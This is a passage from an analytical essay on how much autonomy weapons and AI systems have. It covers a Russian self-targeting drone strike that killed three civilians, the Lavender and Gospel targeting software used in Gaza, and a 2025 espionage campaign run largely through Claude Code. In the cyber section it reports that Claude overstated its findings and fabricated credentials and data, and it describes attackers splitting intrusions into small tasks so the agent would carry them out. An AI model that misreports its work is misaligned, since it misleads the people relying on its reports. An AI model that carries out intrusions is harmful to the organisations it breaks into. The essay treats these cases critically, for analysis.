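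Loose wording makes such claims harder to compare. Digi24 also describes the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company run by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as able to hit its target without human intervention. But in the mission it recounts, a Ukrainian pilot selected a building where a Russian drone team was hiding and pressed a button, and the drone completed the attack after losing its link. This is terminal guidance, in which a person picks the target and the drone steers itself there, so the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 Bumblebee combat missions is not evidence about drones choosing their own targets.

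More than a dozen developers, drone makers and other specialists told Euromaidan Press that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. They meant a single drone that can navigate and can detect, select and strike targets, all without a pilot. One of them, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely. He expected its use to grow within 18 months.

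### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, about six small Russian drones flew toward Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. They were Molniyas, mass-produced fixed-wing drones that resemble model airplanes. Their operators had sent them to a gas station 14 km from the front line, a flight of at least eight minutes at 100 km/h.

One of the drones failed to get around an apartment building near the station, hit its wall and exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died of their injuries. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) recounts that Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two dead and nine injured.

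Kramer's investigation, published on August 24, draws on interviews with Ukrainian commanders and drone experts and on the work of the forensic team that examined the wreckage. According to the investigation, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

Ukrainian air defense commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had cameras and Nvidia modules but no antennas. The Times acknowledges that the lack of an antenna proves little, because a drone can follow a programmed route on the kind of autopilot that aircraft have used for decades. It adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, which is true of a simple autopilot but not of one that steers by landmarks. The module also contained terrain images for landmark navigation, so the chip and the missing antenna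 do not rule out that the drone was flying to a fixed point.

The code is much better evidence. The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said specialists could read which kinds of objects, including propane tanks, the developers had trained the drone to recognize and attack. A drone flying to a fixed point would not need such a list. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

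Only some of this has been checked outside Ukraine. The Times photographed Nvidia modules in the debris of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Nvidia's confirmation therefore covers only the type of computer in the drones that reporters saw. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with the drone's owner. Nothing in the published details makes their account implausible, and it is specific enough for an outside laboratory to check.

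The officials also said that Russia had aimed other test drones in Zaporizhzhia at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centers. They did not know why Russia had chosen these targets. The city's defenses now include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting would not stop a drone flying to stored coordinates, so the defenders evidently believe that the drones search for propane tanks.

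Even if this account is correct, it doesn't establish whether the drone had chosen a target, because it crashed on its approach. It may have locked onto a tank and hit the building on the way, or it may still have been navigating toward the station without a target. In either case, the fatal error was failing to avoid an obstacle, and there is no sign that the software mistook people for propane tanks. A drone flying blindly to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, while a pilot with a working camera link would have had a chance to steer around it.

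### Who chose the target?

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her claim is narrower than some of the headlines because it covers only Russian drones and civilian victims, so it does not rule out that a Ukrainian test killed soldiers in 2024. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths of any kind that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

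Other summaries change the facts. An AI-generated entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident database, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), describes the drone as having "independently selected and struck a gas station". In the Times account, people selected the gas station and the drone missed it.

Whether the targeting was fully autonomous depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the gas station, a person chose it and the software only decided which part to hit, much as a guided drone does on a smaller scale when it picks its point of impact on a military tank that a pilot has marked. If the target was a particular propane tank, no person chose it. Hindustan Times takes the second view, reporting that the operators chose only an area and the drone had to search it for a type of object it was trained to recognize.

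The existing definitions don't clearly establish whether the drone was autonomous. Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon selects its target without human intervention. The operators here presumably did not know which tank the drone would attack, which favors calling it autonomous. However, the American directive also counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", and the tanks at one gas station are arguably such a group. The drone sounds less constrained in the Hindustan Times description, which uses the word "area", than in Kramer's, which says "a particular gas station".

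The published accounts of the strike do not include how far from the station the software was allowed to search, though the stored code might. If the drone could attack only inside the station's boundary, people had made most of the decision. The software was making a much more consequential choice if the drone would have dived at any propane tank it passed on the way, including one behind a house.

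In an analysis for CSIS, cited in Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, Bondar writes that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Her two statements are consistent if "fully autonomous" describes only the final choice of target, while people still plan the mission.

Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, is more reluctant to say that the threshold has been passed. A month after the investigation, she wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones "has not yet arrived". She describes the drones that both countries have deployed in recent years as semi-autonomous. A single experimental strike would not contradict her claim about a whole battlefield. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully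 autonomous drones is plausible within the next few years. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, fears that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

For the argument from experience, what the system is called matters less than which decisions people made and which they left to software. People chose a small area and a category of object. From launch onward, the software navigated and was supposed to make the final choice of target, which nobody could approve or veto. The system had considerably more autonomy than a target lock but was still very narrow. The case is therefore relevant to premise 2, that failures of narrow autonomous systems have stayed contained, even if McAuliffe's more cautious terms are better.

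### How far the strike was contained

The drone flew toward the location its operators had entered, and no published evidence suggests that it was trying to do anything except find and hit an object on its list. It was contained in the same sense as a chess program that only plays chess. But its task was to blow up part of a gas station in a city, so staying within that task did not protect the people nearby.

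The harm was limited in scale because it came from one small drone with a small warhead, not because the software was narrow. An MS001 running the same classifier would carry the much larger explosive charge of a Shahed. Even so, the small drone killed three civilians it was not meant to hit, beside a building that was not its target.

The drone had no radio link, so nobody on the Russian side could stop it, even if they could see it approaching. Someone may have been able to, since Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can film a strike, as Antena 3 notes. Ukrainian defenders could still try to shoot the drone down or catch it in a net, as with any incoming weapon, but that gives the operator no control.

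The technology has also spread. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin, a cheap consumer computer, to four Russian weapon families: the Molniya, the V2U, the MS001 and a cruise missile called the S-71M. Ukraine says it has tested self-targeting drones of its own. Classifiers that recognize trucks or tanks are ordinary software, so an army can copy them onto as many drones as it can build.

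A defender of premise 2 could reply that other weapons do worse. Thousands of Ukrainian civilians have died in Russian air attacks, most of them presumably killed by weapons that don't choose their own targets. Some experts cited by Kramer argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because an unguided bomb or artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit. Targeting software could at least prevent a strike when it finds no match. This is a serious argument when armies give their drones lists of military objects, but it does not help much in Zaporizhzhia, where the list included propane tanks and recognizing them correctly would have meant attacking a civilian business.

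One strike also cannot show how often such drones fail. That would require a count of all the self-targeting flights and a record of what each one hit. Meduza's summary mentions waves of test drones since May but gives no total. Officials said some of the drones landed without exploding. Those failures harmed nobody, as far as is known, and are less likely to make the news than a crash that kills three people.

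The case also gives little support to premise 4, that more capable narrow systems will stay contained too. The drone couldn't get around an apartment building. A more capable one would have cleared the building and reached the propane tanks, and the explosion there might have killed nobody or many more people.

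## Target-generation software in Gaza and the person who approves

A self-targeting drone picks a target and flies into it, whereas the software that the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza only proposes people or buildings as targets. An officer then approves or rejects each one, and an aircrew drops the bomb. Because a human formally approves every strike, this software should be far less autonomous than the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia, but whether it is in practice depends on how much the officer really decides.

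The war began on October 7, 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Most public knowledge of the software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. The second, Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The AI Incident Database also lists this article as *‘Lavender’* (2024).

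The Guardian's own account, which Ednews reposted, uses testimony from the same six officers as Abraham's, so it does not independently confirm his reporting.

### Three systems

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the software might propose a place when satellite images, phone data and informants' reports repeatedly link it to the same militant. In Gaza, that place would often be the militant's family home.

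Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that its AI-based target center generated 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 war. Before that, analysts sometimes produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the military attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars, even 100 to 200 attacks a day used up every target of military value within a few weeks.

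Lavender proposes people as targets. According to Abraham's sources, it gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. People who score above a threshold go on a list of potential targets.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks listed people through their phones and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, usually the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details.

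In late 2023, the targeting of a suspected junior militant reportedly followed these steps. Lavender put a man on the list, and an officer checked the name. Someone then entered it into "Where's Daddy?", and when the alert came, an officer marked the house for bombing. Staff compared the number of civilians likely to die with the number the rules then allowed, and chose a weapon. Three of Abraham's sources said the weapon for junior militants was always an unguided bomb, because guided ones were expensive. The military says the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, which could be true even if it used unguided ones for this group.

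### From training examples to a list

In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabeled learning, in which developers give a program data on people they already believe to be militants, along with unlabeled data on the rest of the population. The program looks for features that are more common in the first group, and the more of them a person has, the higher the person's score.

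A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, gives examples of features that could raise a person's score: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. The book does not name Lavender, so Lavender may not use these features. If it does, the war would have made them much less informative. By late November 2023 about 1.7 million people in Gaza had been driven from their homes, and people often lost their phones or gave them to relatives.

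The training data for this method includes no confirmed civilians. Someone without a label may be a civilian or an unidentified militant, so developers can't count false alarms just by comparing the output with the labels. Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". It also objects that an algorithm's criteria for suspicious behavior are not a legal test. Presuming that someone may be attacked because of a high score reverses the presumption in the laws of war that a person is a civilian.

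A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the examples of "Hamas operatives" used to train it included civil defense workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A program trained on their phone habits will give high scores to other people whose patterns of calls resemble a rescue worker's.

Lowering the threshold tends to add mostly civilians to the list, because militants are a small minority. The formula used earlier for a drone's false matches also applies here. Suppose that Gaza has 30,000 militants and 2.27 million other residents. At a high threshold, the software might list 60 percent of the militants (18,000 people) and 0.05 percent of everyone else (1,135), so about 6 percent of the list is wrong. At a lower threshold, it might list 80 percent of the militants (24,000) and 0.5 percent of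 everyone else (11,350). The list has nearly doubled, but now 32 percent of it is wrong, and 63 percent of the added names are civilians. These rates are invented, but lowering the threshold typically increases the share of wrong names for any score that is better than chance but imperfect.

According to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., officers lowered the threshold on days without enough high-scoring targets and attacked people with lower scores, because their superiors were shouting for more. B. said the list reached 37,000 names at its peak, and the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software began to propose police officers and civil defense workers.

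### Ten percent and twenty seconds

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and judged that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly identified.

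This figure is much less certain than it looks. A sample of 300 with 10 percent errors would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. More importantly, Abraham does not report the threshold Lavender used to select the sample. If the list of 37,000 came from a lower threshold, its error rate was probably higher. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which runs ministries and a police force as well as an army, so some of the 90 percent may not have been fighters.

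An Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, reported by +972 Magazine, allows a rough check of the 90 percent figure. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, more than the estimated total. Islamic Jihad members would account for some of the difference, and the estimate may be too low. But if the estimate were right and covered everyone Lavender was supposed to find, at least 7,000 names, or 19 percent, would have been wrong.

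The error rate also does not show how many people the military killed by mistake, because nobody has published how many of the listed people it attacked. Abraham's sources disagree on this. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, the bombing was nearly over when the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another source said that officers entered tens of thousands of names into the tracking systems a few weeks later, after ground troops had moved in. B. said that the strikes "took out thousands of people".

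There is also no comparison with human analysts. The error rate of analysts choosing people to kill without Lavender could have been lower or higher than ten percent, especially in the weeks after October 7. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The fair comparison would be with analysts who had enough time, since lack of time was the army's reason for using the software.

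The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he spent about that long on each name and reviewed dozens a day. At that speed, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five 40-hour weeks.

The army had enough people to spend more than 20 seconds on each name. Kochavi described its Targets Administrative Division, set up in 2019, as a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 200 of them had worked on the list for eight hours a day, they could have given each name an hour in about 23 days. They had other work, and an hour may not be enough to establish that someone is a militant. Commanders wanted targets sooner than a longer review would have supplied them, but the software did not require anyone to decide in 20 seconds.

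### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of these claims. They told the Guardian that they do not use any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. They describe Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and say the people in it are not confirmed militants whom the military may attack. They say analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that IDF procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. They also reject outright the claim that they had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

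A few days after the article appeared, UPI (2024) reported that IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani had defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyze information before operations.

The denial that any such system exists is hard to reconcile with Unit 8200's own presentation, which described software that rates people by their similarity to known militants and was in use in Gaza in 2021. The military may use "identify" only for an analyst's final confirmation. If so, the two sides disagree more about what happened after the software produced a name than about the software itself.

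Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argues that the accounts differ because the IDF and its defenders describe what the tools were designed for and how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. In its statement, the IDF sets out what its directives require but does not directly deny the 20-second reviews, which fits this reading. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say that the tools play only a preliminary role and that lawyers and senior intelligence officers then examine the proposals. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send proposals back.

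Elliott doubts that the lawyers had time. Israel announced about 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps 10 lawyers were on duty at once. That would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, or about 27 minutes using another official figure of 2,687 targets in the first five days. Both are short times for deciding who may die, but they don't show that the lawyers approved everything unread, and both depend on a guess about the number of lawyers.

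A former military lawyer named Cox replied under Elliott's article that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, and that a careful analyst would treat unnamed sources with great caution. He also said he had taken part in thousands of reviews, and that his concerns had several times stopped a strike that would have killed civilians. Cox was defending how armies select targets, but his account also shows that an army loses a check that can prevent civilian deaths if its reviewers have no time to raise concerns.

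RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary, concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF's use of AI is "more about speed than accuracy". Its author first thought the Gospel played a limited role, but became more worried after the reports on Lavender. The commentary cautions that nobody can fully check the claims unless the IDF gives outsiders access to the systems.

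### What had come out by late 2026

More insiders have since spoken, again anonymously. In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender article, and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. The title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) recounts that one interviewee describes hacking a 12-year-old girl's phone to learn whether her father was at home. It also recounts that commanders approved up to 500 civilian deaths in a strike on one important target. The 2024 Lavender article had reported approvals of about 300.

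The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film offers no independent verification and that its makers did not ask the IDF to respond before releasing it. The figure of 500 comes from a single interviewee. The review also points out that the 24 people discuss different things, such as AI targeting, the burning of homes and efforts to obstruct complaints at The Hague. They therefore can't all be counted as witnesses to how Lavender worked. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the six officers from 2024 are among them.

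The scale of the killing is less disputed. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the Gaza Health Ministry's count of more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials had often challenged the ministry's figures during the fighting, but in January they reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000. The film, released in September, gives a total above 73,000. These totals include militants and civilians, and they do not show which deaths resulted from software proposing a person or building as a target.

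By August 2026, Israel had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks, and no senior officer had stood trial, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. This is the Turkish state broadcaster's summary of an article by Ben Daniel, published in +972 Magazine on November 30, 2026. The article also claims that the military recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after the software had marked them. If that is true, the military's records can't show how often Lavender was wrong, because people marked by mistake were recorded as terrorists too.

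Outside Israel, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak analyzed Lavender and concluded that it violates international humanitarian law. They discuss the analysis in a September 2026 interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. Their conclusion is a scholarly opinion, not a court ruling.

In September 2025 one supplier, Microsoft, cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The decision concerned surveillance data, not Lavender, and came nearly two years after the heaviest reported use of its lists.

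### Does approval amount to control?

Human Rights Watch does not consider any of these tools an autonomous weapon, because a person makes and carries out the decision to attack. The ICRC's definition also excludes them. If the person's approval is a real decision, Lavender is advisory software, and its record provides little evidence about machines that act alone.

Human approval is better judged by whether the person would have refused a bad proposal than by whether someone clicked. According to Abraham's sources, the only required check on a junior target was that the person was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. An officer could do this in seconds by listening to a voice. The check would catch a case where a militant's old phone had passed to a woman but not one where it had passed to his brother or son, and B. said that phones passed to male relatives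 caused most of the mistakes. The officer's approval therefore added no information about whether a particular man was a militant, and B. similarly described his own added value as zero.

The best evidence on this would be how often reviewers rejected a name, and why. Mimran says rejections happened, but neither he nor the IDF gives a number. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret without the reasons, since officers might have rejected names only because too many civilians lived in the building.

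Human Rights Watch adds that people tend to trust software too much even when they can check it. This tendency, called automation bias, is strongest under time pressure, and studies have found that it persists even when other information contradicts the software's output. Ten more minutes per name would therefore help only if officers could also see the evidence behind a score and reject a name without getting into trouble.

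People largely left the choice of individual targets to software, but they kept a good deal of control over other parts of the process, including how many targets there would be. They set the threshold, the definition of a Hamas operative and the number of civilians they were willing to kill. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Commanders could also stop the process, and Abraham's sources said in 2024 that commanders had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure.

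On paper, Lavender had little autonomy. The six officers' account implies that it had a lot in choosing names but none in dropping bombs, while the IDF's account implies that it had almost none at any stage.

### Software or policy

Some of the strongest evidence against blaming the software comes from its critics. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians in Gaza calculated and intentional. In News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), Abraham says the film is about "the policies themselves", not mistakes. On this view, the software mostly supplied names, and the deaths followed from people's decisions to attack junior militants in their homes and to accept many civilian deaths for each one.

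The reported rules support this. Two of the 2024 sources said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. They said the military had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again, because a limit of five made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home. The IDF denies setting such limits for whole categories of target.

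These rules could account for far more civilian deaths than Lavender's errors. An officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with 10 civilians. If 10 of the listed men in 100 such strikes were not militants, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians, counting those 10 men and the 1,000 people at home with the targets. A perfect list would spare the 10 men and the 100 people at home with them, about 11 percent of the total, but not the 900 at home with actual militants. A ban on bombing family homes would spare nearly all of the 1,000.

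The timing also suggests that much of the harm did not depend on automatic use of Lavender. The army approved the automatic adoption of Lavender's lists around the fourteenth day of fighting, by which time officials in Gaza had counted the bodies of 1,903 children and about 1,000 women. Half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that the military attacks these to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Human Rights Watch says that the Gospel reportedly identifies such buildings, but people decided to treat them as targets.

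Ben Daniel accepts that the intent was there from the start but argues that AI provided the means. He recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, first described in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel takes this to show that the army was short of targets and that software then supplied them. But Netanyahu also reportedly said that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, which suggests that the bombing might have been heavy even without a list.

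Both sides can be right, because the expected number of deaths is roughly the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike. The rules on civilian harm mostly determined the deaths per strike, while the software raised the limit on the number of strikes. Before the war, an officer who wanted approval to kill one person at home had to cross-check evidence that the target was a senior militant, find his address and phone number, and learn when he would be home. This took so long that the list held only a few dozen people. A rule allowing 20 civilian deaths per target permits at most 1,000 civilian deaths for 50 targets, but tens of thousands when applied to thousands of junior militants.

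Ben Daniel adds that the software made the policy easier to defend. The laws of war apply to each attack separately, so a process that produces thousands of individually approved strikes can look lawful at every step, however many people die in total. The army's lawyers would have found it much harder to approve an order to flatten a neighborhood.

Lavender is narrow, and no source claims that it did anything except score people. But if the officers' account is right, the number of such strikes had stayed low because people had to do slow work for each target, and Lavender removed that limit by taking over the work. That would be evidence against premise 3 of the argument from experience, which holds that failures stay contained because systems are narrow.

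## Cyber intrusions carried out largely by an AI agent

Lavender scored people, but officers and aircrews carried out the attacks. In September 2025 a group of hackers handed much more of the work to an AI agent, Claude Code, a programming tool that the American company Anthropic builds on its Claude language models. The agent searched computer networks for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the data it took, while people approved a few of the steps.

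Nearly everything outsiders know about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes they work for the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service and banned the accounts. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

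### Where people decided

The group had written a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Anthropic describes six phases, with the work split between the model and the operators as follows.

| Phase | What the model did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organizations to attack |
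| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for likely weaknesses | Little, once they had entered a target |
| Breaking in | Found a usable weakness, prepared the attack and, after approval, carried it out | Whether to go ahead |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tested where they worked | Whether to use them, particularly on sensitive systems |
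| Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Documentation | Recorded the whole operation | Nothing reported |

In one example, the model worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the model worked for two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to take.

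These reviews took longer than the 20 seconds B. reported spending on each name Lavender produced, although each covered hours of work. The operators also had more reason to take them seriously, because an attack based on a false finding would waste their time and might alert the victim, whereas B.'s superiors were mainly pressing him for more targets. The approvals in the cyber campaign were therefore probably real decisions.

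Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams. If so, intruders may have remained in the networks even after the account bans stopped the use of Claude.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work independently and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It doesn't specify whether it measured hours, tasks or commands, which would produce different percentages.

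In the two examples, the operator's share of the work, measured by time, was between about 1 percent (2 minutes against 4 hours) and 14 percent (10 minutes against 1 hour). Measured by commands, it would be far below 1 percent, because the system performed several operations per second at its peak.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. If one operator replaced ten people, the software saved 90 percent of the labor. That matches the top of Anthropic's range, but both figures come from the same company.

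None of these numbers measures decisions. Suppose an intrusion takes 2,000 actions by the model and four approvals by an operator. The model then accounts for 99.8 percent of the steps, but the operator can stop the attack by withholding any of the four approvals. If the group removed the approvals, the model's share would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, but the operator would lose all four chances to stop the attack.

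The model made many smaller choices between approvals, such as which systems to examine and which data looked valuable. It also influenced the operators' decisions, because they relied on its summaries. The operators were in the loop when they gave approvals, but the rest of the time they were at most on the loop, supervising the model.

Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He said the hardest part was building the framework around Claude, which people did, and that the group worked mostly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and not on weekends. Klein offered these hours as evidence that the hackers were state employees, but they also suggest that the campaign depended on people, since a fully autonomous system could have kept running overnight.

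### Results that were not real

Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Such errors are a bigger problem in a long attack, where each step depends on the one before. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attack with *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 80 percent per step, a ten-step attack succeeds only 11 percent of the time. If an operator notices each failure and has the model try once more, the chance of completing a step rises to 96 percent, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 66 percent. A few minutes of checking can therefore change the outcome substantially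 while adding little to the total work.

If "a handful" means three to six, the campaign succeeded against 10 to 20 percent of its targets. Anthropic doesn't say how well the same hackers would have done without Claude, so this rate isn't evidence that Claude helped much or that it was a poor hacker.

### The evidence and its critics

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had published too little. They especially wanted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organizations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the report contained none and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Daniel Card, another researcher,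 called it "marketing guff", according to BleepingComputer, which also asked for technical details and received no reply.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company. That may have helped those organizations defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public check the account.

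The complaint about familiar tools is correct. Anthropic itself says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software for testing security. This counts against any claim that the AI invented new kinds of attack, but not against the claim that it ran the tools with little help. It also weakens Anthropic's argument that the speed of the requests proves the operation was autonomous, because an ordinary scanning program can also send requests faster than a person can type.

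Jen Easterly, a former head of the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency, made the more damaging criticism that outsiders still didn't know which tasks the AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were. Without those details, nobody outside Anthropic can check its figure of 80 to 90 percent.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells Claude and its report recommends AI for cyber defense. But the company was also admitting that its own product had helped intruders enter government agencies, which is bad publicity. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose provider was likely to notice, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best tool available to the group, but there is no public evidence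 for either explanation.

Later references to the case do not independently confirm it. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry on the campaign, but it cites the same source, Anthropic's report, for every technique. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, calls the campaign "a qualitative change" and also cites Anthropic.

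The claim that such a campaign was technically possible has better support. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University built a similar framework around a publicly available version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. Their work makes Anthropic's account of what happened in September easier to believe, but doesn't confirm it.

### Other intrusions of 2025

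Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 hackers were still copying text back and forth between a chatbot and their own tools. *'Vibe-hacking' rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025) reports that by the summer, a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organizations within a month and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

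Anthropic considers this extortion case less autonomous than GTG-1002 because a person directed the operation throughout. But Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes the company as writing that the criminal let Claude make "both tactical and strategic decisions". The model decided which data to take and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. In GTG-1002, people made the final decision about data. The criminal in the earlier extortion case may therefore have delegated less of the work but more of the important decisions, a difference that a single percentage would not show.

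*FragBench* (2026), a paper introducing a test for detecting attacks hidden in harmless-looking requests, lists both cases among dozens of incident reports. In another case, someone with no relevant skills used Claude to start selling ransomware. QUIETVAULT, malware reported in November 2025, used an AI tool on the victim's computer against the victim. The evidence is uneven, and for some entries investigators only inferred that the attackers had used AI. The list shows that AI-assisted crime was varied by the end of 2025, but it does not show that most of it was autonomous.

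### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some attackers had built their own frameworks, and others had downloaded public ones. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what a typical attack looks like.

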